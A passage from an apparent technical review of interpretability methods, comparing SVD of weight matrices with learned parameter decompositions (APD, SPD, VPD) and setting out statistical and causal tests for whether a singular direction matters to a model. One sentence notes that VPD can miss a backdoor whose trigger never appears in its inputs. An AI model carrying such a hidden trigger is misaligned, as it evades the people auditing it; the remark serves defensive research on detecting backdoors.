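$$\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}6&-6\\-6&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}15&0\\0&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

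Each matrix on the left has rank one. The three matrices read and write along $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, with strengths of 10, 5 and 12, and no two of these directions are perpendicular. The sum is diagonal, so its singular vectors are the coordinate axes, with singular values of 15 and 12. None of the three mechanisms lies along an axis, and the strongest is 45 degrees from both, so deleting either singular component would damage all three.

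No method could identify the original mechanisms from this matrix alone. If we reverse the sign of each direction's second coordinate, we get three different mechanisms, along $(2,-1)$, $(1,-2)$ and $(1,1)$, that add up to exactly the same matrix. Telling the two sets apart would require information about which inputs the matrix receives or how later layers respond to its output.

Weighting the matrix by its input covariance doesn't solve this either, because the result still has at most two components, with perpendicular write directions. PCA has the same limit when features are in superposition. Both kinds of SVD also analyze one matrix at a time, so neither can identify a mechanism that spans several layers.

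### Learning the pieces

*Parameter decomposition* uses the model's behaviour to choose the pieces, which don't have to be perpendicular. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's parameters as one vector and look for vectors that add up to it. One of these vectors could represent a fact such as the colour of the sky, even if the fact involves many neurons in several layers. Removing that vector should change the output when the model uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

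*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD) splits a network's parameters into components and trains them to meet three conditions. The components must sum to the original parameters, as few as possible should be necessary on each input, and each should be simple. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

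APD measures the simplicity of each component by its singular values $\lambda$, and penalises the sum of $\lambda^p$ over them, with $p$ below 1. If $p = 0.5$, a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1. A matrix with two nonzero singular values of about 0.71 has the same Frobenius norm but a penalty of about 1.68. Training therefore favours components of low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew: the toy model of superposition, a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and a network that spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three. But each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so 1,000 components of a 67-million-parameter model would have 67 billion parameters in total.

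In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identify two further problems with APD: it works only if the researcher chooses the number of active components almost exactly right, and its gradient estimates are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. Their replacement, *stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), breaks each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

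SPD also tests the importance of subcomponents by removing them. A small network predicts a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with $g = 0$ can therefore be removed completely, partly or not at all, while one with $g = 1$ always stays. A separate penalty pushes the importances towards zero. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones, although the researchers had to group the subcomponents into larger mechanisms themselves.

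### A direct comparison with the SVD

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) compared SPD with the SVD on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model had to find an earlier copy of a special token and predict the token that followed it. SPD found a single active subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix had 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

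For the comparison, Christensen and Smith decomposed every matrix with the SVD and removed singular components one at a time, always choosing the matrix where the removal changed the predictions least. SPD matched the original model's predictions with fewer pieces. However, the SVD procedure could remove only the smallest remaining component of each matrix, so it had to keep a useless component with a large singular value whenever the model needed a smaller one. A baseline that could remove any singular component, as the learned masks for GPT-2 could, would have been stronger.

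They also applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Of the 96 active subcomponents, two in the first MLP responded only to Bryant's name and one only to Woods's. Suppressing these directions in the original model sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport but had little effect on unrelated facts.

With so little data, the decomposition can learn a new mechanism that gives the right answers, such as a few pieces in the last layer that write "golf" directly to the residual stream. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of layers at each training step, so that the pieces had to work alongside the original weights. Even so, a decomposition can fit a handful of sentences in many ways that would fail on others.

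### Adversarial removal

The method that scaled this approach to a complete language model is *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $V_c$ is a read direction, $U_c$ is a write direction and $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. The formula resembles an SVD, but neither set of directions has to be perpendicular, and the lengths of the two vectors take the place of a singular value. A separate transformer predicts the causal importances from the model's activations at all layers. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of zero.

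As in SPD, training removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents. VPD also adjusts the masks to search for the removals that most change the original predictions. This adversarial search can't remove any part of a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but it can combine removals of the others in any way.

Suppose two subcomponents add +5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would count as unnecessary under a test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

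The requirement also rules out a kind of memorisation. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, marked as important only for that example and chosen to give the right output. With all the other components off, this decomposition would reproduce the model's answers without showing how the model works. It fails when the other components can be switched on in any combination, because they interfere with the output.

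VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most damaging removals found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random removals |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Size of the remainder | Large entries in $\Delta$ |

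The loss includes a frequency penalty because a rank-one matrix can perform more than one function. Some subcomponents in earlier decompositions did one thing when the input pointed along the read direction and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on $n$ tokens and 0 elsewhere, its frequency penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, which is about 25.4 for eight tokens. Splitting the subcomponent into two, each important on four of those tokens, reduces the total to about 18.6 without changing the importance loss.

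These losses also avoid a problem with taking the SVD of a head's value and output matrices separately. The singular vectors of those matrices depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. Changing the coordinates turns one set of VPD subcomponents into another, but the model behaves the same with either set, whichever subcomponents are removed. Only the penalty on the size of $\Delta$ depends on the coordinates.

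### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text collection, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever important enough to count as alive. Each token used 205 of them on average.

An SVD of the same matrices would give up to 768 components for each matrix, or 18,432 in total. VPD could have used more, but it ended up with fewer live subcomponents. In layer 1, it had 15 for the query matrix, 48 for the key, 226 for the value and 97 for the output. Since VPD never used more subcomponents than the SVD allows, the main difference here is in which directions it uses and how it selects them.

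The next table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
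| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises perplexity by about 26%, so the ones rated unimportant are still useful together, even if each matters little.

The model also remains vulnerable to an adversary that searches for damaging removals. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up small amounts of interference from circuitry that a token doesn't use. They would still like more robustness than this, but they don't know how much is enough.

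### Comparison with transcoders

A *transcoder* is a network trained to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. It is wider than the layer but uses few of its units at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it takes the layer's function into account, but it replaces the original weights with new ones. A *cross-layer* transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

When each method replaced all four MLP layers, VPD lost less accuracy than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active pieces. This held for three ways of counting the pieces, including by their total number of parameters. However, VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. According to the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), VPD's clear lead disappeared when the methods were trained and scored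 on matching objectives, though it still performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

The interpretability score measured how well a language model could pick out the one text that didn't activate a VPD subcomponent or transcoder feature from several that did. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final predictions. The comparison ignored VPD importances below 0.1, which made VPD's scores much better. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since removing those subcomponents hardly changes the loss.

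VPD's clearest advantage concerned *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, and the number of live ones stayed roughly constant, while the number of live transcoder features grew with dictionary size. This suggests that the VPD count depends more on the model than on the chosen dictionary size, as one would hope for features of the model.

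The method also found attention mechanisms that would be hard to see one head at a time, because most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 had weights in every head. For example, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and one key subcomponent responds to "it", and together they help the model recognise phrases like "it is". An SVD of each head's QK matrix would split such a mechanism across the heads.

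### Six subcomponents or 150

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. In one, they turned off everything outside the chosen set, and keeping just six subcomponents raised the probability to 0.895. Four of these carried information about gender from "princess" to the next token, and two responded to "lost" and promoted pronouns.

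Six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they don't fully explain it, because the model also relies on others to suppress competing answers. An adversary that could partly restore the other subcomponents reduced the word's probability to below 0.0005. When the search had to find a set that could withstand such an adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the word's probability under attack was 0.443.

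The same concern applies to the learned masks over GPT-2's singular directions, which didn't face an adversary.

### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, we should be able to change that job without disturbing much else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a subcomponent in layer 2's MLP output matrix that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its read direction but replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that every emoticon would become a surprised face.

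The edit worked, though with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA adapters trained on examples of the desired behaviour. An adapter trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but larger ones on other text. An adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both.

The paper acknowledges that it picked a favourable case, because the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The editing method was the first one tried, and the last layer still processes the new write direction before it reaches the output. The experiment shows that an interpretable edit is possible, but LoRA remains the better choice when enough labelled examples are available.

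### What VPD gives up

The circuits in the study are still incomplete explanations. The study uses gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but it doesn't identify the function that connects them. A gradient can also underestimate an influence, for instance when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Explaining how subcomponents interact inside the MLP's nonlinear function is harder, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on that.

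They also lack a general measure of how simple a mechanism is. Rank and frequency are proxies, and a subcomponent may combine unrelated jobs in ways that neither captures. Mechanisms that span several matrices require a further grouping step, which currently groups only subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it would miss a query and a key that always work together at different positions.

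The model is also very small by current standards. VPD has to train both the subcomponents and a second transformer that predicts their importance, and every training step includes a search for damaging removals. An SVD of the weights requires no training or text.

VPD needs text, which brings back part of the original problem. It measures importance only on the inputs it is given, so a mechanism that is never active on them can end up among the dead subcomponents or in $\Delta$. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is one example, as it was for the weighted SVD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to weight changes as well, but measuring importance would still require inputs that use those changes.

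## Testing whether a singular direction matters to the model

Computing an SVD gives a full set of perpendicular directions for any matrix, even one of random numbers. Researchers have to find out afterwards which directions matter to the model, whereas training a parameter decomposition already involves removing pieces and checking the model's predictions. Several tests can help, and each rules out a different mistake.

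### How far noise can turn a direction

A label is of little use if the direction changes whenever someone collects slightly different data. Let $C$ be a symmetric matrix, such as an activation covariance, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and let $\hat C$ be a noisy version of it. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits the angle $\theta_j$ between their $j$th eigenvectors. In the form that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) prove in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*,

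$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat C - C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})} .$$

The norm is the spectral norm, and both gaps in the denominator must be greater than zero. The first component has no neighbour above it, so only the gap below it counts. The original theorem compares the eigenvalues of one matrix with those of the other, while the newer form needs the gaps in only one matrix. The newer form holds for any two symmetric matrices, so a researcher can use the gaps in the measured covariance without knowing the true covariance. Both forms depend on noise and gap in the same way, since the original bound is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the gap, according to *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020).

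Suppose the noise has size 0.1. With a gap of 2, the sine of the angle is at most 0.1, so the direction turns by less than 6 degrees. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 2, which gives no limit because a sine never exceeds 1. The direction can then turn by as much as 90 degrees. For example, adding $\mathrm{diag}(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1.1,\ 1)$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 1.1)$, whose leading eigenvector is perpendicular to the original one. The same noise doesn't change the leading eigenvector of $\mathrm{diag}(3,\ 1)$, which has a gap of 2.

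For a weight matrix, the noise might come from rounding the weights or from a few more training steps. Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors in 1972. The version that Yu and colleagues prove is

$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,(2\sigma_1 + \lVert E\rVert)\,\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\sigma_{j-1}^2-\sigma_j^2,\ \sigma_j^2-\sigma_{j+1}^2)},$$

where $E$ is the change in the matrix. It applies to read and write directions alike. Take the earlier example of an OV matrix whose 64 singular values fall from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio. With noise of size 0.1, the leading directions turn by at most 28 degrees, but the bound gives no limit for the last ones. These are worst cases, and noise spread evenly over the matrix usually does much less.

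### When to report a subspace

If several components have similar singular values, the group may be stable even though its members are not. The theorem also applies to groups, where only the gaps between the group and the components outside it matter. Suppose three components have variances of 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0. Noise of size 0.1 can swap the first two, but the plane they span turns by at most about 8 degrees. A researcher should then report the plane and avoid labelling its axes. If the first two variances were exactly equal, the choice of axes within the plane would be arbitrary. The bound is informative only when the gap is more than twice the noise, so a reasonable rule is to merge neighbouring components until the gaps around the group are well above twice the noise.

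A researcher can estimate the noise in a set of activations by resampling the documents with replacement, recomputing the covariance and running the SVD again. Resampling whole documents is better than resampling single tokens, because tokens from the same document resemble each other, and treating them as independent makes the directions look more stable than they are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing, points out that such resampling can reuse stored activations, so the model doesn't have to run again.

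The absolute cosine between the old and new vectors measures the stability of a single direction. For subspaces, let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the old subspace, and let the columns of $\hat V$ be the same for the new one. The singular values of $\hat V^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

Large subspaces overlap considerably by chance. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic and compared the top 89 of 128 write directions in the first layer at the start and end of training. The average cosine was 0.775, almost the same as the 0.773 for random subspaces of that size.

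A direction can also vary between training runs without being an artefact. The top 60 directions from runs with different random seeds overlapped no more than random directions did. But the networks had learned much the same representation in different coordinates. When Mehendale and Chopra used training inputs to fit a rotation from one network's hidden activations to another's, the second network's output layer reached 95.8% accuracy on the rotated activations, compared with 1.0% without the rotation.

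Resampling can't show that the model uses a direction, because any feature of the data that every sample shares, such as a massive activation, produces a very stable first component whether or not the model uses it.

### Baselines for labels

People are good at finding themes in lists of words. Researchers can check a set of labels by also labeling some directions that shouldn't have a meaning, using the same procedure and without telling the annotators which are which.

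| Source of the comparison directions | What it means if their labels are just as good |
|---|---|
| Random directions in the whole space | The labelling procedure finds themes almost anywhere |
| Random rotation of the singular vectors within their own subspace | The subspace may be meaningful, but its singular vectors aren't special |
| Singular vectors of the untrained network | The themes come from the inputs or the architecture, not from training |

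For an attention head with 64 write directions, the rotation only requires multiplying the matrix that holds them by a random 64×64 orthogonal matrix. This gives 64 new perpendicular directions that span the same space. Millidge and Black's control for GPT-2 used random Gaussian matrices, so it addresses only the first row of the table. Franco and colleagues rotated singular vectors, but they were testing whether attention scores were sparse, not whether the vectors had better labels.

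Principal components need the same care, because they can correlate with a property of the text even when the model is untrained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity. The 2025 paper ran BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and computed the principal components at every layer. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive ($p < 0.05$).

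Checking 50 components in each of 12 layers makes 600 tests, so about 30 will pass at the 5% level by chance. The authors deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after a correction.

A simple correction is to shuffle the sentiment labels, record the largest correlation over all 600 tests, and repeat. The real maximum should exceed nearly all the maxima from shuffled labels. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05.

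A probe trained on the random BERT's activations also classified the reviews better than chance. This wasn't only luck, because a random network still preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate sentiment. A shuffled-label test could correctly detect this information, but only the comparison with random weights shows that training needn't have put it there.

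*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) gives an example where two sensible baselines lead to different conclusions. The study grouped the average activations for different tokens into categories in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Untrained checkpoints had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones, so training clearly matters. But while the separation between clusters was hundreds of times larger than for shuffled categories, it was only 1.1 to 1.75 times larger than in random Gaussian points with the same covariance.

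Abrahao considers this baseline deliberately strict, because meaningful categories help create the covariance. Since the baseline has exactly the same principal components as the real data, it can test a claim that the activations form clusters, but not a claim about which directions vary most.

Some measurements give the same result for almost any data. If $K$ class averages have equal lengths after centring, their mean pairwise cosine must be $-1/(K-1)$, because centred vectors add up to zero. For ten classes that is about −0.11, whatever the model has learned. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier claims for this reason.

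### Keeping the top, the bottom or a random selection

If a model still works after a researcher truncates one of its matrices to the top ten components, it might have worked as well with any other ten. Mehendale and Chopra tested this on networks that learned to add two numbers modulo 97. These networks show *grokking*, meaning they memorise the training examples early and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. For each trained matrix, the researchers found the smallest number of top components that preserved 99% of the test accuracy. They then kept the same number of bottom components, randomly chosen components, or directions from a random subspace instead.

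| Matrix | Number kept | Top | Bottom | Random components | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, MLP input | 13.0 of 128 | 99.80 | 5.50 | 3.50 | 12.49 |
| Transformer, MLP output | 8.7 of 128 | 99.95 | 5.50 | 4.42 | 8.00 |
| Transformer, embedding | 7.7 of 97 | 99.74 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Transformer, unembedding | 8.8 of 98 | 99.86 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 6.02 |
| Separate MLP, first layer | 89.1 of 128 | 99.26 | 28.26 | 31.26 | 22.74 |

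The last four columns give test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 14 transformers or 15 MLPs, and chance is about 1%. The researchers chose the number of components to make the "top" column high, so the evidence is in the other three. In the transformer, no other selection of the same rank came close to the top selection's accuracy. The MLP results are weaker evidence because the MLP needs most of its directions, and its top and bottom selections share about 50 of them.

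The controls match the rank of the truncated matrix but not its Frobenius norm. Thirteen random directions out of 128 keep on average only a tenth of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm, far less than the top 13 do, so some of the damage may come from shrinking the layer's output, whichever directions remain. A further control could add random noise to the original matrix, with the same Frobenius norm as the part discarded by keeping only the top 13 directions. If the model performed well with the truncation but not with the noise, the choice of directions would matter, not just the amount removed.

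Mehendale and Chopra list the assumptions behind reading the table as evidence about mechanisms. One, which the controls test, is that the directions with large singular values carry the computation and don't just reflect optimiser noise, drift during training or dense features with no preferred direction. Another is that the relevant structure is linear and orthogonal, which features in superposition or on a curved surface would violate.

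Accuracy is also a coarse measure of damage, because the scores can change a lot before the top answer changes. Measuring the change in the outputs themselves, for example by KL divergence, avoids this problem. In the MLP, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 in the period after the network began to generalise, while the number needed to keep its outputs within 10% stayed at about 122. The scores of the correct answers had moved further ahead of the alternatives, but the MLP hadn't become simpler. In the transformer, the count based on outputs also fell, from 27–53 directions per matrix to 8–13.

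A direction can affect the model's output even if the model can do without it. When the researchers set the MLP's unneeded directions to zero, accuracy stayed above 99%. When they added noise to those directions, with 0.3 times the length of the activation, accuracy fell to 71%. The same amount of noise in the needed directions lowered it only to 92%. The neurons in this MLP square their inputs, which multiplies anything in the unneeded directions by the signal in the others.

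A removal test can also fail to show that a direction matters because other parts of the model do the same job. Millidge and Black gave this explanation for why single deletions rarely changed GPT-2's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such redundancy as a central difficulty for causal methods. Removing suspected duplicates together partly addresses the problem, but only if researchers can identify them.

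Modular addition is a very clean task, and Mehendale and Chopra leave open whether language models have such compact solutions. Deleting small components could seriously damage BERT and Pythia, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

### How a swap can succeed through a dormant pathway

Swapping the activation along one direction between two prompts seems to give stronger evidence that the direction matters than removing it does, because the answer has to change in a predicted way. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed that a swap can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

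A network with three hidden units illustrates their explanation. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x,\ 0,\ x)$, and the output is their sum weighted by $0$, $2$ and $1$. The output is therefore $x$, and only the third unit contributes to it. The first unit varies with $x$, but its weight is $0$, so it has no effect on the output. The second unit is *dormant* because it is always $0$, although changing it would change the output.

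Now swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve the third unit. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the activations are $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$, and the swap gives

$$h + \big(v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\big)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is now $2\times2+1 = 5$, the same as if $v$ had carried the input. The second unit produced this effect, although the variation came from the first.

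In GPT-2 Small, the MLP output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity form its *null space* and have no effect on the layer's output. Much of the information in the residual stream will also appear in those dimensions. The remaining directions form the *row space* and can write almost anything to the stream. The SVD of the output matrix separates the two spaces, because the read directions with nonzero singular values span the row space. A principal component of the neuron activations may mix both.

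Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They used two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and DAS learned a single direction along which swapping the activations' components between the prompts should change the answer. They ran the test on the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and again on the residual stream after that layer. The first column of numbers shows how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the average preference was gone.

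| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the table.

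They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along a learned MLP direction could change where the model placed the Eiffel Tower, for example, but swapping only the direction's row-space part or the whole MLP activation could not. They also proved that each swap along a direction has an equivalent rank-one edit to the weights, of the kind that ROME makes. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the fact was stored in that layer.

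### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the name "illusion" and to the evidence. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper under discussion. They see the effect as a fact about distributed representations, because activations vary along many directions and there is no reason why that variation should avoid a later matrix's null space.

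To support this, they apply the row-space test to the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The row-space part of its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$. Swapping along that part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects the one correct direction.

The example depends on whether one first rescales the row-space parts to length one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ reaches 2.6 in the same test, which is better than the correct one. With rescaling, both directions reach the full 5. Wu and colleagues remark that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network the illusion disappears. With a single output there is only one row-space direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions either way. The toy network shows that the test isn't a definition of faithfulness, but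 it provides little evidence about how well the test works in GPT-2.

The critics' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. The reduction in preference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. In the experiments on facts, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of prompts and was tested on the same pair, so it could have learned just to return the other answer.

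Their own rerun on GPT-2 confirmed the main numbers. Intervening on the residual stream at layer 8 flipped 70% of answers, while intervening on the MLP flipped 4%. They also traced the information to the attention heads. No single head in that layer was enough, and the two most important heads together flipped less than 20% of answers.

The two groups agree that this MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names, but they disagree on whether its learned direction should ever have counted as a success. The most persuasive evidence for the original warning is the swap of all MLP neurons, because it doesn't depend on how one splits a direction into parts. If swapping one direction has an effect that swapping the whole layer doesn't, that effect probably doesn't reflect how the layer normally works.

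Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where information has no other path around the swap, and checking which components write to and read from the direction. Wu and colleagues' advice to train on many examples and test on different ones is also worth following.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A direction can pass all these tests on one kind of text and still describe the model poorly on other kinds. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by building the simplified model that an interpretation implies and comparing its predictions with the original model's.

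The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences, computed their SVD, and projected all queries and keys onto the top few directions before calculating attention. In another version, they replaced each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster.

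With four SVD directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. With eight directions, the simplified model failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled correctly. Simplifying with clustering led to similar gaps between the simplified model and the original.

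One of the leading components encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even. This distinguishes depth 3 from depth 4, but not depth 3 from depth 5. Consistent with this, when the models made mistakes at moderate depths, they typically attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The finer distinctions that the model needs for harder sequences appear to have less variance, so truncation removes them first.

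*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a simpler case, a small network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, a change that requires no data. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This is still a failure of the explanation, because the simplified model answers correctly in cases where the original doesn't. Simplified models should therefore be compared with the original's predictions, including its mistakes, rather than with the correct answers.

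The researchers repeated the SVD test on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time preserved more of the original model's correct predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The largest effect came from simplifying a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the function. When that head kept only 16 of its 64 directions, the model's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in the unfamiliar languages.

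Computing the SVD on a wider range of inputs might close some of these gaps, but only for the kinds of input included. The models were also small, and the study simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### What each claim needs

Researchers often make one claim about a direction and then a stronger one without new evidence. The next table lists four common claims in order of the evidence they require, except that the first two are independent of each other.

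| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It varies in this data | Centred activations, a check for outlier tokens, and gaps well above the resampling noise | Whether any later layer reads it |
| The layer can transform it strongly | A large singular value in a stated measure of length, from the full OV or QK product where there is one | Whether real inputs contain it |
| The model uses it here | Ordinary inputs differ along it; removing it changes the outputs more than a random change of the same size; swaps of normal strength work on new prompts and don't depend on a null space | Whether other components do the same job, and whether the result holds for other text |
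| It is part of a general mechanism | All the evidence for use, plus known components that write and read it, and a simplified model that predicts the original's successes and mistakes on new kinds of input | Behaviour on inputs unlike any in the tests |
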